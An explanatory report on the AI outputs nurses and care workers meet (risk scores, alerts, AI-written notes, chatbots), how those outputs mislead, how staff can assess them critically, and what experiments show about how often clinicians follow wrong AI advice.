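# How nurses and care workers assess AI outputs and recognise misleading information

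## Which AI outputs do nurses and care workers meet, and how can they be wrong?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health and social care is software that estimates, classifies or writes things that staff used to work out or write themselves. In a hospital, it may estimate which patients are developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In a care home or private home, it may turn a spoken account of a visit into a written note. Much of this output goes to frontline care staff, the nurses and care workers who deal directly with patients, residents or clients. Care workers are paid to give personal care or support and are usually not registered nurses.

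In *Deciding with the machine*, an editorial on nursing judgement, Limongi (2026) points out that nurses receive most of the signals from AI systems but have the least part in designing and evaluating them. Frontline staff are also often the last people who can stop a wrong output from reaching a patient or resident. A misleading output is one that would lead a reasonable user to a wrong belief or action because it is false, incomplete or unsuited to the person receiving care.

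### Four kinds of output

A risk score is software's estimate, given as a number or category, of how likely one person is to have an event such as sepsis or a fall. An alert is the message staff get when a score or measurement crosses a set limit. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a hospital nurse in Nevada, describes a sepsis alert for an elderly woman who had just arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. This is Hart's own account, and the hospital said it could not comment on the case. The woman may well have had sepsis,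 as the alert indicated, but the standard treatment was unsafe for her.

Other software assesses images. For example, a community nurse photographs a leg ulcer with a phone, and an app traces the edge of the wound, calculates its area and suggests whether it has shrunk since last week. It is unclear how many staff use such apps in daily work. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Home-Care and Community Nursing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of AI in this kind of nursing, including image recognition, up to May 2026 and found 16. Many of them were about building or validating a tool rather than using it routinely.

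AI-written text is far more common. It includes care plans, summaries of long records, and visit notes that a program drafts from a spoken conversation. In the University of Oxford's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care*, care workers described using ChatGPT or products made for social care to draft care plans, activity plans and meeting notes. This was especially common among workers whose first language is not English.

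Nurses and care workers also meet chatbot answers. The Oxford researchers also heard of care workers typing in a resident's symptoms and asking what they might mean. Stanford Medicine has a tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. Scientific American reports that at Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya telephones patients before a heart procedure to give instructions and answer questions, and that a nurse there testified that nurses must still check its work. Patients hear Sofiya's answers before any nurse does. A chatbot answer can also be harder to check than a visit note, because the note can be compared with the conversation it was based on, while there may be nothing to compare the answer with.

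### How the software arrives at an output

Developers build a predictive model from the records of many past patients whose outcomes they know. A computer searches for the weights that best link the recorded values (age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory values) to what happened afterwards. A simple model multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a percentage. More complex models combine the values in ways that nobody could follow by hand, but they also produce a number. If the number passes a set limit, staff get an alert.

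A model might give a patient a 20% risk of falling this week. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with that score will fall. The score doesn't identify which 20, so it can be accurate for the group but of little help in predicting whether a particular patient will fall.

Image software works in much the same way, but it uses the colour and brightness of each point in a photograph instead of pulse and blood pressure, and it is trained on pictures labelled by specialists instead of on old records.

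Chatbots and AI-written notes depend on a language model, which the Oxford white paper describes as a system for word prediction. The software splits text into pieces, each a word or part of a word. Drawing on its training on a vast body of writing, the model uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for every piece that could come next. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because the software can pick different pieces each time, the same question can get two different answers. To draft a visit note, a program first transcribes the conversation, then has the language model continue from the transcript. Many chatbots now also search the web before they answer, which gives the model better material, but it still produces sentences one piece at a time.

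The way an output is presented is poor evidence of whether it is correct. A colleague who is unsure hesitates or fetches someone, but a risk score calculated from a mistyped blood pressure looks the same on the screen as a correct one. Training makes language models write fluent, confident sentences, so an invented dose reads as smoothly as a real one. Limongi wants every alert to show what triggered it and how uncertain the model is. That would help a good deal, but a confidence level is calculated from the same records and has the same gaps.

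### Ways in which an output can mislead

Some outputs are false, and the fault may lie in the data. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports group discussions with 38 intensive care nurses in Istanbul. One nurse remarked that the monitor readings an AI system relies on may be wrong, so she would check them first and then reassess the patient. Of the 38 nurses, 31 rarely used AI in their unit, so they were describing how they would reason more than what they do. Language models can also produce fabrications, better known as hallucinations, which have no basis in the record, the conversation or the cited source.

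An output can also mislead by leaving out something important, even if every word is accurate. For example, a visit summary might record the new dressing but omit the resident's remark that she felt dizzy on the stairs. Alerts can be incomplete too. UC Davis Health in California tried out BioButton, a sensor on the patient's chest that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse on the unit, told Scientific American that its notifications flagged a change in vital signs without giving specifics, and that she often followed them up and found nothing.

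AI outputs can also be out of date. Good practice in social care changes, and the Oxford white paper warns that a model trained before a change may keep recommending the old practice. Web search reduces this risk but does not remove it, because a search can also return old guidance. A risk score can be out of date within a day if it uses the morning's blood results and the patient has deteriorated since lunch.

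An output that is right in general but wrong for a particular person is harder to spot. The fluids in Hart's case are one example. The Oxford white paper gives another, in which someone asks a chatbot how to help a person up after a fall and gets a method that sounds sensible but may not be the safest. The model has no information about the person beyond what the care worker typed, so its answer won't account for a hip replacement she didn't mention.

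Finally, an output may be wrong more often for some groups of people than for others, for instance because the old records included few people from those groups. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that some algorithms in patient care had turned out to be racist. At UC Davis, the nurses asked how BioButton would work on different body types and, by Beebe's account, got few clear answers.

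These failings need different kinds of checking. Anyone with the record open can catch a false blood pressure or an invented allergy. Only someone who knows the resident will notice that an answer ignores the hip replacement. A nurse who sees one patient at a time may miss a bias against one group, because it appears only when somebody compares many cases.

### Relying too much and relying too little

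Limongi describes a hypothetical novice on a hospital ward who notices that a patient is getting subtly worse but delays telling anyone because the system has flagged nothing. This is an omission error, a failure to act because the AI gave no warning. He also imagines a night-shift nurse who gets her third sepsis alert about patients who look stable to her. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. She may be right about all three patients, but if a fourth has sepsis and she dismisses that alert too, she has rejected correct advice, which is under-reliance.

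Suppose a care home uses software to draft its care plans. According to one resident's plan, she can stand up with help from one person, but she has needed two since a fall last week. A care worker on the early shift sees her wince and grip the bed rail, but he follows the plan on his tablet and helps her up alone. He has made a commission error, which means acting on wrong AI advice. Researchers usually call this over-reliance when they count how often it happens.

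The care worker saw the wince, and the novice on the ward saw the patient getting worse, but both gave this evidence too little weight compared with what the software displayed or failed to display. This is automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means deciding case by case, following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A nurse who dismissed every alert would avoid over-relying on the system, but she would also lose the benefit of the correct alerts. Appropriate reliance is difficult because nobody knows for certain, at the moment of decision, whether the advice is right.

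### How many staff use AI

The best recent figures come from four surveys. *Kunstmatige intelligentie (AI) in de zorg* (Arts, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research institute Nivel, covers Dutch nurses, care workers and related staff. Utrechtzorg's *Onderzoek AI-geletterd in de zorg* (2026) covers a larger Dutch group from hospitals, elderly care, disability care, mental health care and general practice. Incredible Health's *Annual State of Nursing Report* (2026) comes from a US recruitment company with an interest in the subject. The scientific publisher Elsevier polled nurses and doctors worldwide between December 2025 and February 2026, and TechTarget's *Less than half of nurses are using AI, despite interest* reports the main results.

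| Survey | Country | Who answered | Share using AI at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and colleagues | Netherlands | 890 nurses, care workers and related staff | 54.3% |
| Utrechtzorg | Netherlands | 4,809 care staff in five sectors | 58% (sometimes or regularly) |
| Incredible Health | United States | 2,240 nurses | 44% (15% a year earlier) |
| Elsevier, in TechTarget | Worldwide | 692 nurses | 41% (physicians: 57%) |

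Together, these surveys suggest that about half of nurses use AI at work, give or take ten percentage points, but they asked different questions. *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* (Axios, 2026) describes Elsevier's 41% as the share who use AI frequently. If so, the share who ever use it would be higher. The Dutch samples may lean towards people interested in AI. *AI in de zorg* (Arts, van Lierde and colleagues, 2026) reports a 33.8% response rate among members of Nivel's standing panel, and another 119 people answered through an open link.

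The Nivel survey is the most useful of the four because it separates the occupations. It found that 37.6% of care workers used AI at work, compared with 85.3% of nurse specialists, who have a master's degree. The main use was looking up information (43.7% of all respondents), followed by record-keeping (15.5%) and training and professional development (13.9%); 6.7% used AI when making decisions about care. Record-keeping with AI was more common in community nursing (32%) than in hospitals (4.9%). About two thirds of the users had started on their own initiative, and seven in ten had used AI for less than a year. So much of this use consists of staff asking questions of tools that their employer may never have tested. Similarly, Incredible Health found that 65% of the US nurses who use AI turn to a general-purpose assistant such as Copilot or ChatGPT, though that figure comes from a chapter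 on job-hunting and may include use unrelated to patients.

Surveys probably undercount alerts and risk scores, because a nurse who gets a sepsis warning from the hospital's record system may not think of it as AI. Of the Dutch respondents, 8.1% did not know whether they used AI at work.

The nearest figures on AI use by care providers in England come from the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026). Of the 1,085 providers that responded, 43% used monitoring equipment with sensors, such as fall detectors or acoustic monitors, and 27% used no care technology. The department did not ask which of these devices contain AI. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's *Survey of nursing and midwifery workforce seeks views on AI and workplaces* should fill part of the gap for the United Kingdom, with findings due later in 2026.

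### What the person in the room can see

The argument for using frontline staff as a check on AI is that software can use only what a sensor measured or somebody entered, while staff also see things that nobody recorded. Obermeyer's examples of what the medical record lacks are how patients answer questions and how they walk. Similarly, a care worker who has washed and dressed the same man every morning for two years knows that he usually complains about the water and notices when he doesn't.

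Managers at UC Davis told nurses that BioButton could help detect strokes caused by bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke. The early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking the patient, and the device measured none of them. The hospital dropped BioButton after about a year. Beebe said nurses were noticing the really sick patients much faster than the device did, while the hospital said the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

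Staff and software miss different things, so the view from the bedside is not always the better one. A nurse with eight patients is away from each of them most of the time, while a sensor can stay in the room. Nobody rereads a thousand pages of notes before a shift, and one Stanford physician reported that the tool for questioning records found buried information that helped a team diagnose a patient's cancer. A check by staff adds most when they have evidence that was never recorded.

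They also need the time to use it. In the Nivel survey, 65.5% of respondents agreed that the professional is fully responsible when AI makes a mistake. Limongi thinks this is unfair as long as employers and suppliers blame the nurse who "should have verified" but don't give her the means to verify.

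## What does it mean to assess an AI output critically?

Assessing an AI output critically means working out, before acting on it, whether it is right for this person at this moment, and being able to say why. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it similarly, as checking the output against the clinical evidence, the patient's situation and the nurse's own professional judgement, and being able to explain why it should or should not guide care. A nurse who acts on every sepsis alert will be right whenever the alert is right, but she hasn't assessed the alerts and would also act on a wrong one.

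### The steps

The nursing papers of 2026 don't set the skill out as a sequence, but most of their advice fits into six steps. Take an invented case. A man of 80 is on a surgical ward, two days after a hip operation, and software rates his risk of a pressure ulcer as low. (A pressure ulcer is a wound that forms where skin stays pressed against a bed or chair for too long.)

His nurse first needs to know what the tool predicts, for which patients, and whether the hospital has approved it. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) calls these pre-use checks. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) adds the question of whether anyone has validated the tool on patients like her own. She can't find that out in the middle of a shift, so realistically this step happens once, when the tool arrives on the ward, and the employer has to supply most of the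 answers. At the bedside, she should remember something short, for example that the score is calculated from entries in the record and that nobody has looked at the man's skin to produce it.

Next, if there is time, she forms her own view. She looks at his heels and lower back before she opens the score, because a nurse who has already read "low risk" may look less hard. Some experimental evidence supports this order. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, lists "cognitive forcing" (designs that make people think before they accept advice) among the measures that helped people use AI advice well. Most kinds of explanation made no difference, and neither did showing how uncertain the AI was, which is a reason for caution about Limongi's proposal to show the trigger and the uncertainty on every alert. Nearly all the experiments used lay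 people, though, so they are only a rough guide to nurses. An alert makes this step harder because it arrives before the nurse has thought about the patient, but she can still go and look at him before she reads what the system recommends.

Then she compares the output with the person and with the record. The man's heels are red, and the entry in his record that he walks without help dates from admission, before the operation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed a nurse in Shanghai who, when the monitoring system flags an abnormal value, measures it again by hand and decides from the patient's condition whether it is truly abnormal. Ibrahim and colleagues' list of post-use checks also includes comparing the output with clinical guidelines and local policy, which matters more for a suggested treatment than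 for a score.

Comparing only tests what the output contains, so she also has to look for what is missing. The man has hardly eaten since the operation, which raises his risk, and nobody has charted it. This is probably the hardest step, because nothing on the screen shows the gap. It helps to think first about what a colleague who knew him well would have mentioned, and then check whether the output includes it.

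She also considers how much harm a mistake would do. If she treats him as high risk and he isn't, staff will turn him more often for a few nights and he will sleep badly. If she trusts the low score and it is wrong, he may get a wound that takes months to heal. She therefore needs much less evidence to set aside a low score than a high one. The possible harm should also determine how long she spends checking, because nobody can go through every step for forty alerts in a shift. She can simply read through a draft plan for an afternoon's activities, but she should check a dose against the prescription.

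Finally, she accepts the output, corrects it, rejects it or asks somebody about it. Here she would correct it by updating the mobility entry and the food chart so that the software can recalculate the score, and she would start relieving the pressure on his heels in the meantime. If the new score were still low and his heels still red, she would reject the score and rely on the condition of his skin. A care worker who can see that a plan looks wrong, but has no access to the record behind it, will often do best to ask, if the employer has named somebody to answer.

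### AI literacy, operating skill and suspicion

AI literacy is broader than critical assessment. Li and colleagues divide AI literacy in nursing into five attributes: theoretical knowledge of AI, technical proficiency, critical evaluation, awareness of ethics and responsibility, and the ability to work with AI as part of a team. Critical evaluation isn't guaranteed by the other four. A nurse who can explain how a language model picks its next word may still sign a note with an invented allergy in it, and a care worker who has never heard of training data may notice at once that a care plan names the wrong leg. People who know about AI have an advantage mainly in knowing where to look for errors, for instance because they know that fluency is no sign of accuracy.

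Knowing how to operate an AI tool is different from being able to judge its output. Li and colleagues use the phrase "can-use-but-cannot-judge" for a pattern that Dodson and colleagues saw in nursing students. Without systematic training, the students could often run the AI tools but did not connect the output with clinical reasoning or with differences between patients. In a study by Tseng and colleagues, which Li and colleagues also cite, some students called up the AI system easily but had great difficulty explaining the basis for its recommendations.

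Working nurses also distinguish judging an AI output from operating the device. Chen and colleagues interviewed 22 emergency nurses from two Shanghai hospitals, all of whom used AI triage (software that sorts patients by urgency), smart monitors or similar devices every day. The nurses said they needed to think critically about outputs, which the researchers list separately from operating the devices and coping when they fail. One nurse said she readjusts the monitoring system after false alarms and feels like an engineer. Another recalled that the triage system had got a patient with several illnesses wrong, so the nurse decided on the urgency without it. Noticing that a suggestion does not fit the patient takes clinical judgement rather than the operating skill needed to readjust a monitor. These are the nurses' own accounts, and nobody checked whether the nurse's triage was better than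 the software's.

Critical assessment also differs from suspicion, since rejecting every output takes no more thought than accepting every one. Li and colleagues give the illustrative case of a seriously ill patient who has been in bed for a long time and whom the software correctly rates as high risk for a pressure ulcer. Some staff respond with the standard package of turning and pressure relief, without checking the patient's skin, nutrition or tolerance of different positions. Others find out what the rating is based on, reassess the patient, adjust the care and explain it to the patient. Suspicion would not help here because there is no error to find. The second group does better because they consider what the warning means for this patient.

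### Three definitions and what they rest on

Li and colleagues identified their five attributes through concept analysis, a method that traces how writers use a term and how its meaning shifts. They searched seven databases up to October 2025 and kept 34 publications. Two researchers independently extracted definitions and descriptions from these. The analysis is a careful account of what nursing authors mean by AI literacy, but it does not show whether nurses who have more of it make fewer mistakes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that studies have not yet established a direct link between AI literacy and patient safety.

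NAIL-G (Nursing Artificial Intelligence Literacy and Governance) is more practical. Ibrahim and colleagues place critical assessment mainly in one of its five domains, Quality, Safety & Risk. Before using a tool, the nurse confirms its purpose, appropriate uses and approval status. Afterwards, she checks its recommendation against guidelines, policies and patient data, records where appropriate that AI was involved, and reports hazards and near misses. The framework also gives the organisation duties, such as keeping a list of approved tools and learning from incidents. Nurses could make few of these checks without the organisation's support. For example, a nurse cannot confirm a tool's approval status if nobody has recorded it.

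NAIL-G has a limited basis relative to its scope. It combines 14 frameworks and guidance documents, including World Health Organization guidance on AI and a position statement of the American Nurses Association. One author screened the candidate documents alone, though the co-authors reviewed the resulting list. Three of the 14 documents are about using AI to write journal articles, which explains why one domain covers scholarship and publication and gives little help at the bedside.

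NAVIGATE-AI is meant to be a memory aid for use beside the patient. Alqaisi and colleagues give it seven components: navigate outputs critically, understand limitations and biases, recognise ethical responsibilities, safeguard patients through human oversight, evaluate the evidence, apply AI alongside clinical judgement, and integrate AI literacy into practice. Its most useful part is a question to ask about any alert: "does this output align with my clinical assessment?" Nurses can answer this only if they have made their own assessment. The components' initials don't match the name, which is odd for a memory aid. They spell NURSE-AI, the original name, which the team changed after finding another 2026 publication with the same name.

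The framework draws on a review of 14 sources, 11 of them reviews themselves. The three original studies examined what nurses know and think about AI, not whether they catch its errors. The team then asked 31 nursing and healthcare professionals, 24 of them in Jordan, to rate how relevant each component was. On average, 78% rated a component as relevant or highly relevant, below the team's 90% threshold. Understanding limitations and biases was rated lowest, at 68%, and safeguarding patients highest, at 94%. Only three of the seven components reached the separate threshold for single components, which was also 78%. Raters with a background in AI or nursing informatics were no more favourable (75% on average).

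Neither paper reports evidence that its framework reduces errors. Ibrahim and colleagues state that NAIL-G still needs testing in teaching and in practice, and Alqaisi and colleagues did not examine usability or patient outcomes. Alqaisi and colleagues searched the literature up to September 2026 and discuss two other nursing frameworks, but not NAIL-G, which came out in April. Research groups seem to be producing these frameworks faster than anyone is testing them. Still, most of what the two frameworks recommend is sensible, and a hospital could reasonably use their questions without treating either framework as proven.

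### Questionnaires

The easiest way to measure the skill is to ask people how good they are at it. Li and colleagues found that two general questionnaires are used most often. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale has 12 statements on awareness, use, evaluation and ethics, each rated from 1 to 7. The Meta AI Literacy Scale has 34 items, each rated from 0 to 10, and also covers people's confidence in their own ability. Neither fully captures critical evaluation in nursing care, and Li and colleagues found no validated scale made for nurses.

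Both questionnaires score above 0.9 on Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1 and measures how closely people's answers to different items correlate. That is good reliability, but it doesn't show that the answers are true, since a nurse who overrates herself on every item is still consistent. Trust ratings have a similar weakness. Raees and Papangelis point out that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. A questionnaire can help a manager find out who feels unprepared, but it can't show who would notice a wrong dose.

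Ibrahim and colleagues instead suggest counting measures such as completed safety checklists, recommendations that staff verified, and errors that an audit finds in AI-assisted notes. The audit comes closest to measuring the skill itself, while a completed checklist shows only that somebody ticked the boxes. They also propose counting incident reports, but a rise could mean that the software is making more mistakes or that staff are getting better at spotting them.

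### Measuring what people do

A behavioural test gives people a set of outputs, some of which the researchers know to be wrong, and records what they do with each one. Researchers can still easily count the wrong thing. Suppose software suggests the next step in care for each of 100 patients and is right about 85 of them. Two nurses, Joan and Peter, each follow 80 of the suggestions and decide for themselves on the other 20.

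| | Joan | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions followed, out of 85 | 68 (80%) | 78 (92%) |
| Wrong suggestions followed, out of 15 | 12 (80%) | 2 (13%) |
| All suggestions followed, out of 100 | 80 | 80 |

Peter and Joan agree with the software equally often, but Peter's judgement is better. Joan follows four in five suggestions whether they are right or wrong, which is no better than choosing 80 at random. She over-relies on 12 of the 15 wrong suggestions, while Peter over-relies on 2. He also under-relies less, rejecting 7 right suggestions to her 17. A hospital that monitored only how often staff agree with the software would see no difference between them.

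A better test also records what people thought before they saw the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. Without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a person who agrees with correct advice used it or would have given the same answer anyway.

Researchers can calculate two rates from the answers a person gives before and after seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often she changes to the right answer when she started out wrong and the AI was right. If a nurse has 10 such cases and changes to the right answer in 7, her rate is 70%. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she started out right and the AI was wrong. If she has 8 such cases and keeps her answer in 6, her rate is 75%. Someone who always defers to the AI scores 100% on the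 first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who never does scores the reverse, so doing well on both requires telling good advice from bad.

Researchers haven't settled on these measures. About half of the 22 studies used an older approach that considers only whether the final decision was right, given the advice. If a person starts out wrong, gets wrong advice and still ends up right, the older approach counts this as appropriate reliance, while the newer one excludes the case. The studies also measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance, so a training course that only made people more distrustful could look like a success.

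Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that clinicians don't simply accept or reject AI advice. They may take one part of a recommendation and leave the rest, and wrong advice can still help if it prompts a test or an early follow-up. An experiment that offers only "accept" and "reject" can't record a nurse correcting an output or asking a colleague, though these are often the best things to do. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure reliance, but in realistic work, and would consider the patient's outcome as well as the AI's narrow task.

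The objection is strongest for AI-written text. A visit note with eleven accurate sentences and one invented one can't be marked right or wrong as a whole, and a nurse who deletes the invented sentence has neither followed nor rejected the note. It makes more sense to count how many planted errors she finds and how many correct sentences she spoils. Raees and Papangelis found little research on how to measure reliance on this kind of text, even though nurses and care workers now read a lot of it.

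### A formula for joint error

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, offers a way to estimate how often a nurse and an AI system will be wrong together:

error = R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p)

R is reliance, the probability that the nurse follows the AI. A is the AI's accuracy, the share of its outputs that are right. p is the nurse's own accuracy when she decides without the AI. The first half of the formula covers the times when she follows the AI and it is wrong, and the second half covers the times when she decides for herself and is wrong.

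Joan follows 80% of suggestions, so R is 0.80, and the software is right 85% of the time, so A is 0.85. Suppose her own decisions are right 80% of the time, so p is 0.80. The first half comes to 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 and the second to 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The total is 0.16, or 16 errors per 100 patients.

Peter has the same R and A as Joan, so if his own decisions are also right 80% of the time, the formula gives 16 errors for each of them. This is correct for Joan, who follows 12 wrong suggestions and makes 4 mistakes of her own. But Peter follows only 2 wrong suggestions and makes 4 mistakes of his own, so he makes 6 errors. The software alone would have made 15, slightly fewer than Joan makes with it and far more than Peter does.

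The formula fails for Peter because multiplying R by (1 − A) is correct only if the nurse is as likely to follow a wrong output as a right one. This is true of Joan, and critical assessment should change it. To describe Peter, the formula would need two values of R, one for right suggestions (0.92) and one for wrong ones (0.13).

Tajima partly addresses this with a variant in which a factor, ρ, reduces the first half of the formula. If ρ is 0.5, the nurse catches half of the wrong recommendations that she would otherwise have followed. For new nurses on complex tasks, the AI accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% drops from about 78% to about 52%. Tajima chose the values of ρ and p as illustrations rather than estimating them from data, but the comparison suggests how much could depend on this skill.

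Tajima's main thresholds come from a simpler model, R(1 − A), which assumes that a nurse is never wrong when she decides for herself. In that model, keeping errors below 10% requires the AI to be right about 89% of the time when new nurses do complex tasks, and about 81% of the time when experienced nurses do simple ones. Tajima calibrated the link between accuracy and reliance on nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 lay people recruited online used an AI system to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet their date again. Nurses may well follow software more or less readily than these participants did, and only experiments with nurses can show whether they do. Tajima also set the effects of experience and task difficulty himself, from theory and earlier research. He advises readers to use the thresholds to compare kinds of user and task, not as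 exact targets, so it would be a mistake to write them into a purchasing contract.

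## How often do staff follow wrong AI advice, and why?

Few experiments have given practising nurses AI advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the two that yield a simple rate, nurses and doctors followed 39% and 50% of the wrong advice. A larger experiment, mostly with nursing students, measured how well participants told emergencies from other cases, and they could no longer do so when shown the most misleading predictions. No comparable experiment with care workers seems to exist, so the evidence comes from nurses, students, doctors and lay people.

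### Ten patients in intensive care

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University published the larger experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates with varying clinical training who took part through a course-related activity. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

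For every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. One condition showed only this information. A second added the AI's percentage estimate of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. A third instead marked the data that the AI treated as relevant, and a fourth included both the percentage and the markings. The AI's judgements ranged from good to bad across the cases.

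*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

The fall can exceed 100% because it is measured against the gap between people's concern for emergencies and their concern for everyone else. Some invented averages show how this works.

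| | Concern for emergencies | Concern for other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 60% better | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 100% worse | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 120% worse | 4 | 5 | −1 |

When people perform 100% worse, they can no longer tell patients in danger from stable ones. When they perform 120% worse, they worry more about the stable patients, so a nurse with time for only one patient would choose a stable one over one in danger.

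These percentages describe the two ends of the range, so they don't show the effect of an average prediction. They are still alarming because participants given misleading predictions mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa, in cases that the algorithm struggled with but participants working without AI handled easily. Combining human judgment with the software should have reduced errors in these cases.

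The AI Frontiers article calls the participants nurses, but 97% of them were students. The analysis accounted for differences in clinical experience, though 12 licensed nurses are too few to show whether qualified staff would have been better at resisting wrong AI advice.

### Photographs of wounds

A research group in Osnabrück, Germany, has tested a much larger number of qualified nurses. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking, Hübner and colleagues (2024) analysed answers from 133 nurses and 77 physicians, who judged whether photographs of chronic wounds showed maceration (skin that is swollen and soft from too much contact with fluid). Participants first judged six photographs on their own, to measure their individual skill. They then judged six with an AI recommendation beside each picture, and three of these recommendations were wrong. The researchers had told participants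 to expect recommendations, but not that some might be incorrect.

On average, participants agreed with about 39% of the wrong recommendations. The researchers also compared groups with a regression that separated the effect of each characteristic from the others.

| Groups compared | Agreement with wrong advice | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| No certified wound care training / certified | 45.8% / 29.1% | 12.5 points |
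| Nurses / physicians | 39.4% / 37.5% | 9.1 points |
| Men / women | 44.4% / 34.3% | 7.9 points |
| Aged 40 or over / under 40 | 39.9% / 37.6% | none |

The gap between nurses and physicians is tiny in the raw figures and becomes apparent only after adjustment, perhaps because more of the nurses had the wound care certificate. Participants agreed with wrong advice less often if they had done better on the first six photographs, and more often if they rated the system as more useful.

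The 39% figure overstates how many people the software misled. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who would have got the photograph wrong unaided also counts as agreeing with the wrong advice. In a later study by the same group, staff without AI gave wrong answers about a fifth of the time. If the photographs in the two studies were about equally hard, roughly half of the 39% would have been wrong anyway. The researchers counted an answer of "not sure" as half an agreement, but their findings were the same when they left those answers out.

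*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 physicians and nurses who made 1,338 decisions about the same kind of photograph. The two papers have such similar designs that they probably share most of their participants, which would make the second more a fuller analysis than an independent confirmation. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision tenfold, apparently compared with incorrect advice.

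Odds are easily mistaken for probabilities. In an invented example, people who are right 60% of the time after wrong advice have odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Ten times those odds is 15, which corresponds to being right about 94% of the time. That is a very large improvement, but far less than tenfold. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), reports the result as a tenfold increase in probability, which is impossible for anyone who was already right more than 10% of the time.

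The advice affected decisions more than people's own characteristics did. The odds of a correct decision were 2.44 times as high for people with high accuracy on the first photographs, 1.89 times as high for those with longer work experience and 1.40 times as high for those with a relevant qualification. Profession made no significant difference this time, which suggests that the gap between nurses and physicians in the 2024 analysis is not robust. Overall, introducing the AI had no clear benefit or harm, presumably because the gains from the correct advice and the losses from the incorrect advice cancelled out.

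The same group then compared unaided staff with software in *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025). They gave 481 healthcare professionals 30 photographs and no time limit. The professionals were right 79.3% of the time and the software 90%. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and with only 30 photographs, the software's true accuracy could lie anywhere from 73% to 98%. The photographs were also easier to judge than wounds in daily practice, because the researchers kept only those on which a panel of wound experts had agreed unanimously. The same model was 77% accurate when its developers first tested it.

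Even on these clear pictures, staff without a wound qualification were right 73% of the time, significantly less often than the software. Staff with a qualification were right 85% of the time. Unqualified staff therefore had the most to gain from good advice, but the 2024 study suggests that such staff are also the most likely to accept bad advice. Busch, Kücking and Hübner, in *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, draw the same conclusion from their group's work.

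### A newer experiment with nurses

In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) tested 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians online. Participants read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation written by a language model. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated how far they trusted it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for a right decision and lost ten for a wrong one.

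Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and 84% of the right ones, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They accepted the wrong recommendations even though they lost points for doing so and found out after each of these cases that the AI had been wrong.

This pilot study has considerable weaknesses. Participants came from a paid survey panel, and nobody checked their licences. Diagnosis of this kind is not most nurses' job, and Choudhury and colleagues say they were not trying to test it. Participants also did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so some who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it unaided.

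### From the experiments to a ward

About half of the advice was wrong in both the wound study and the vignette study, and no hospital would knowingly keep software with that error rate. Choudhury's participants accepted 26 wrong recommendations for every 100 cases they judged. If software on a ward were wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and nurses followed half of the wrong outputs, they would follow two or three wrong outputs per 100 cases.

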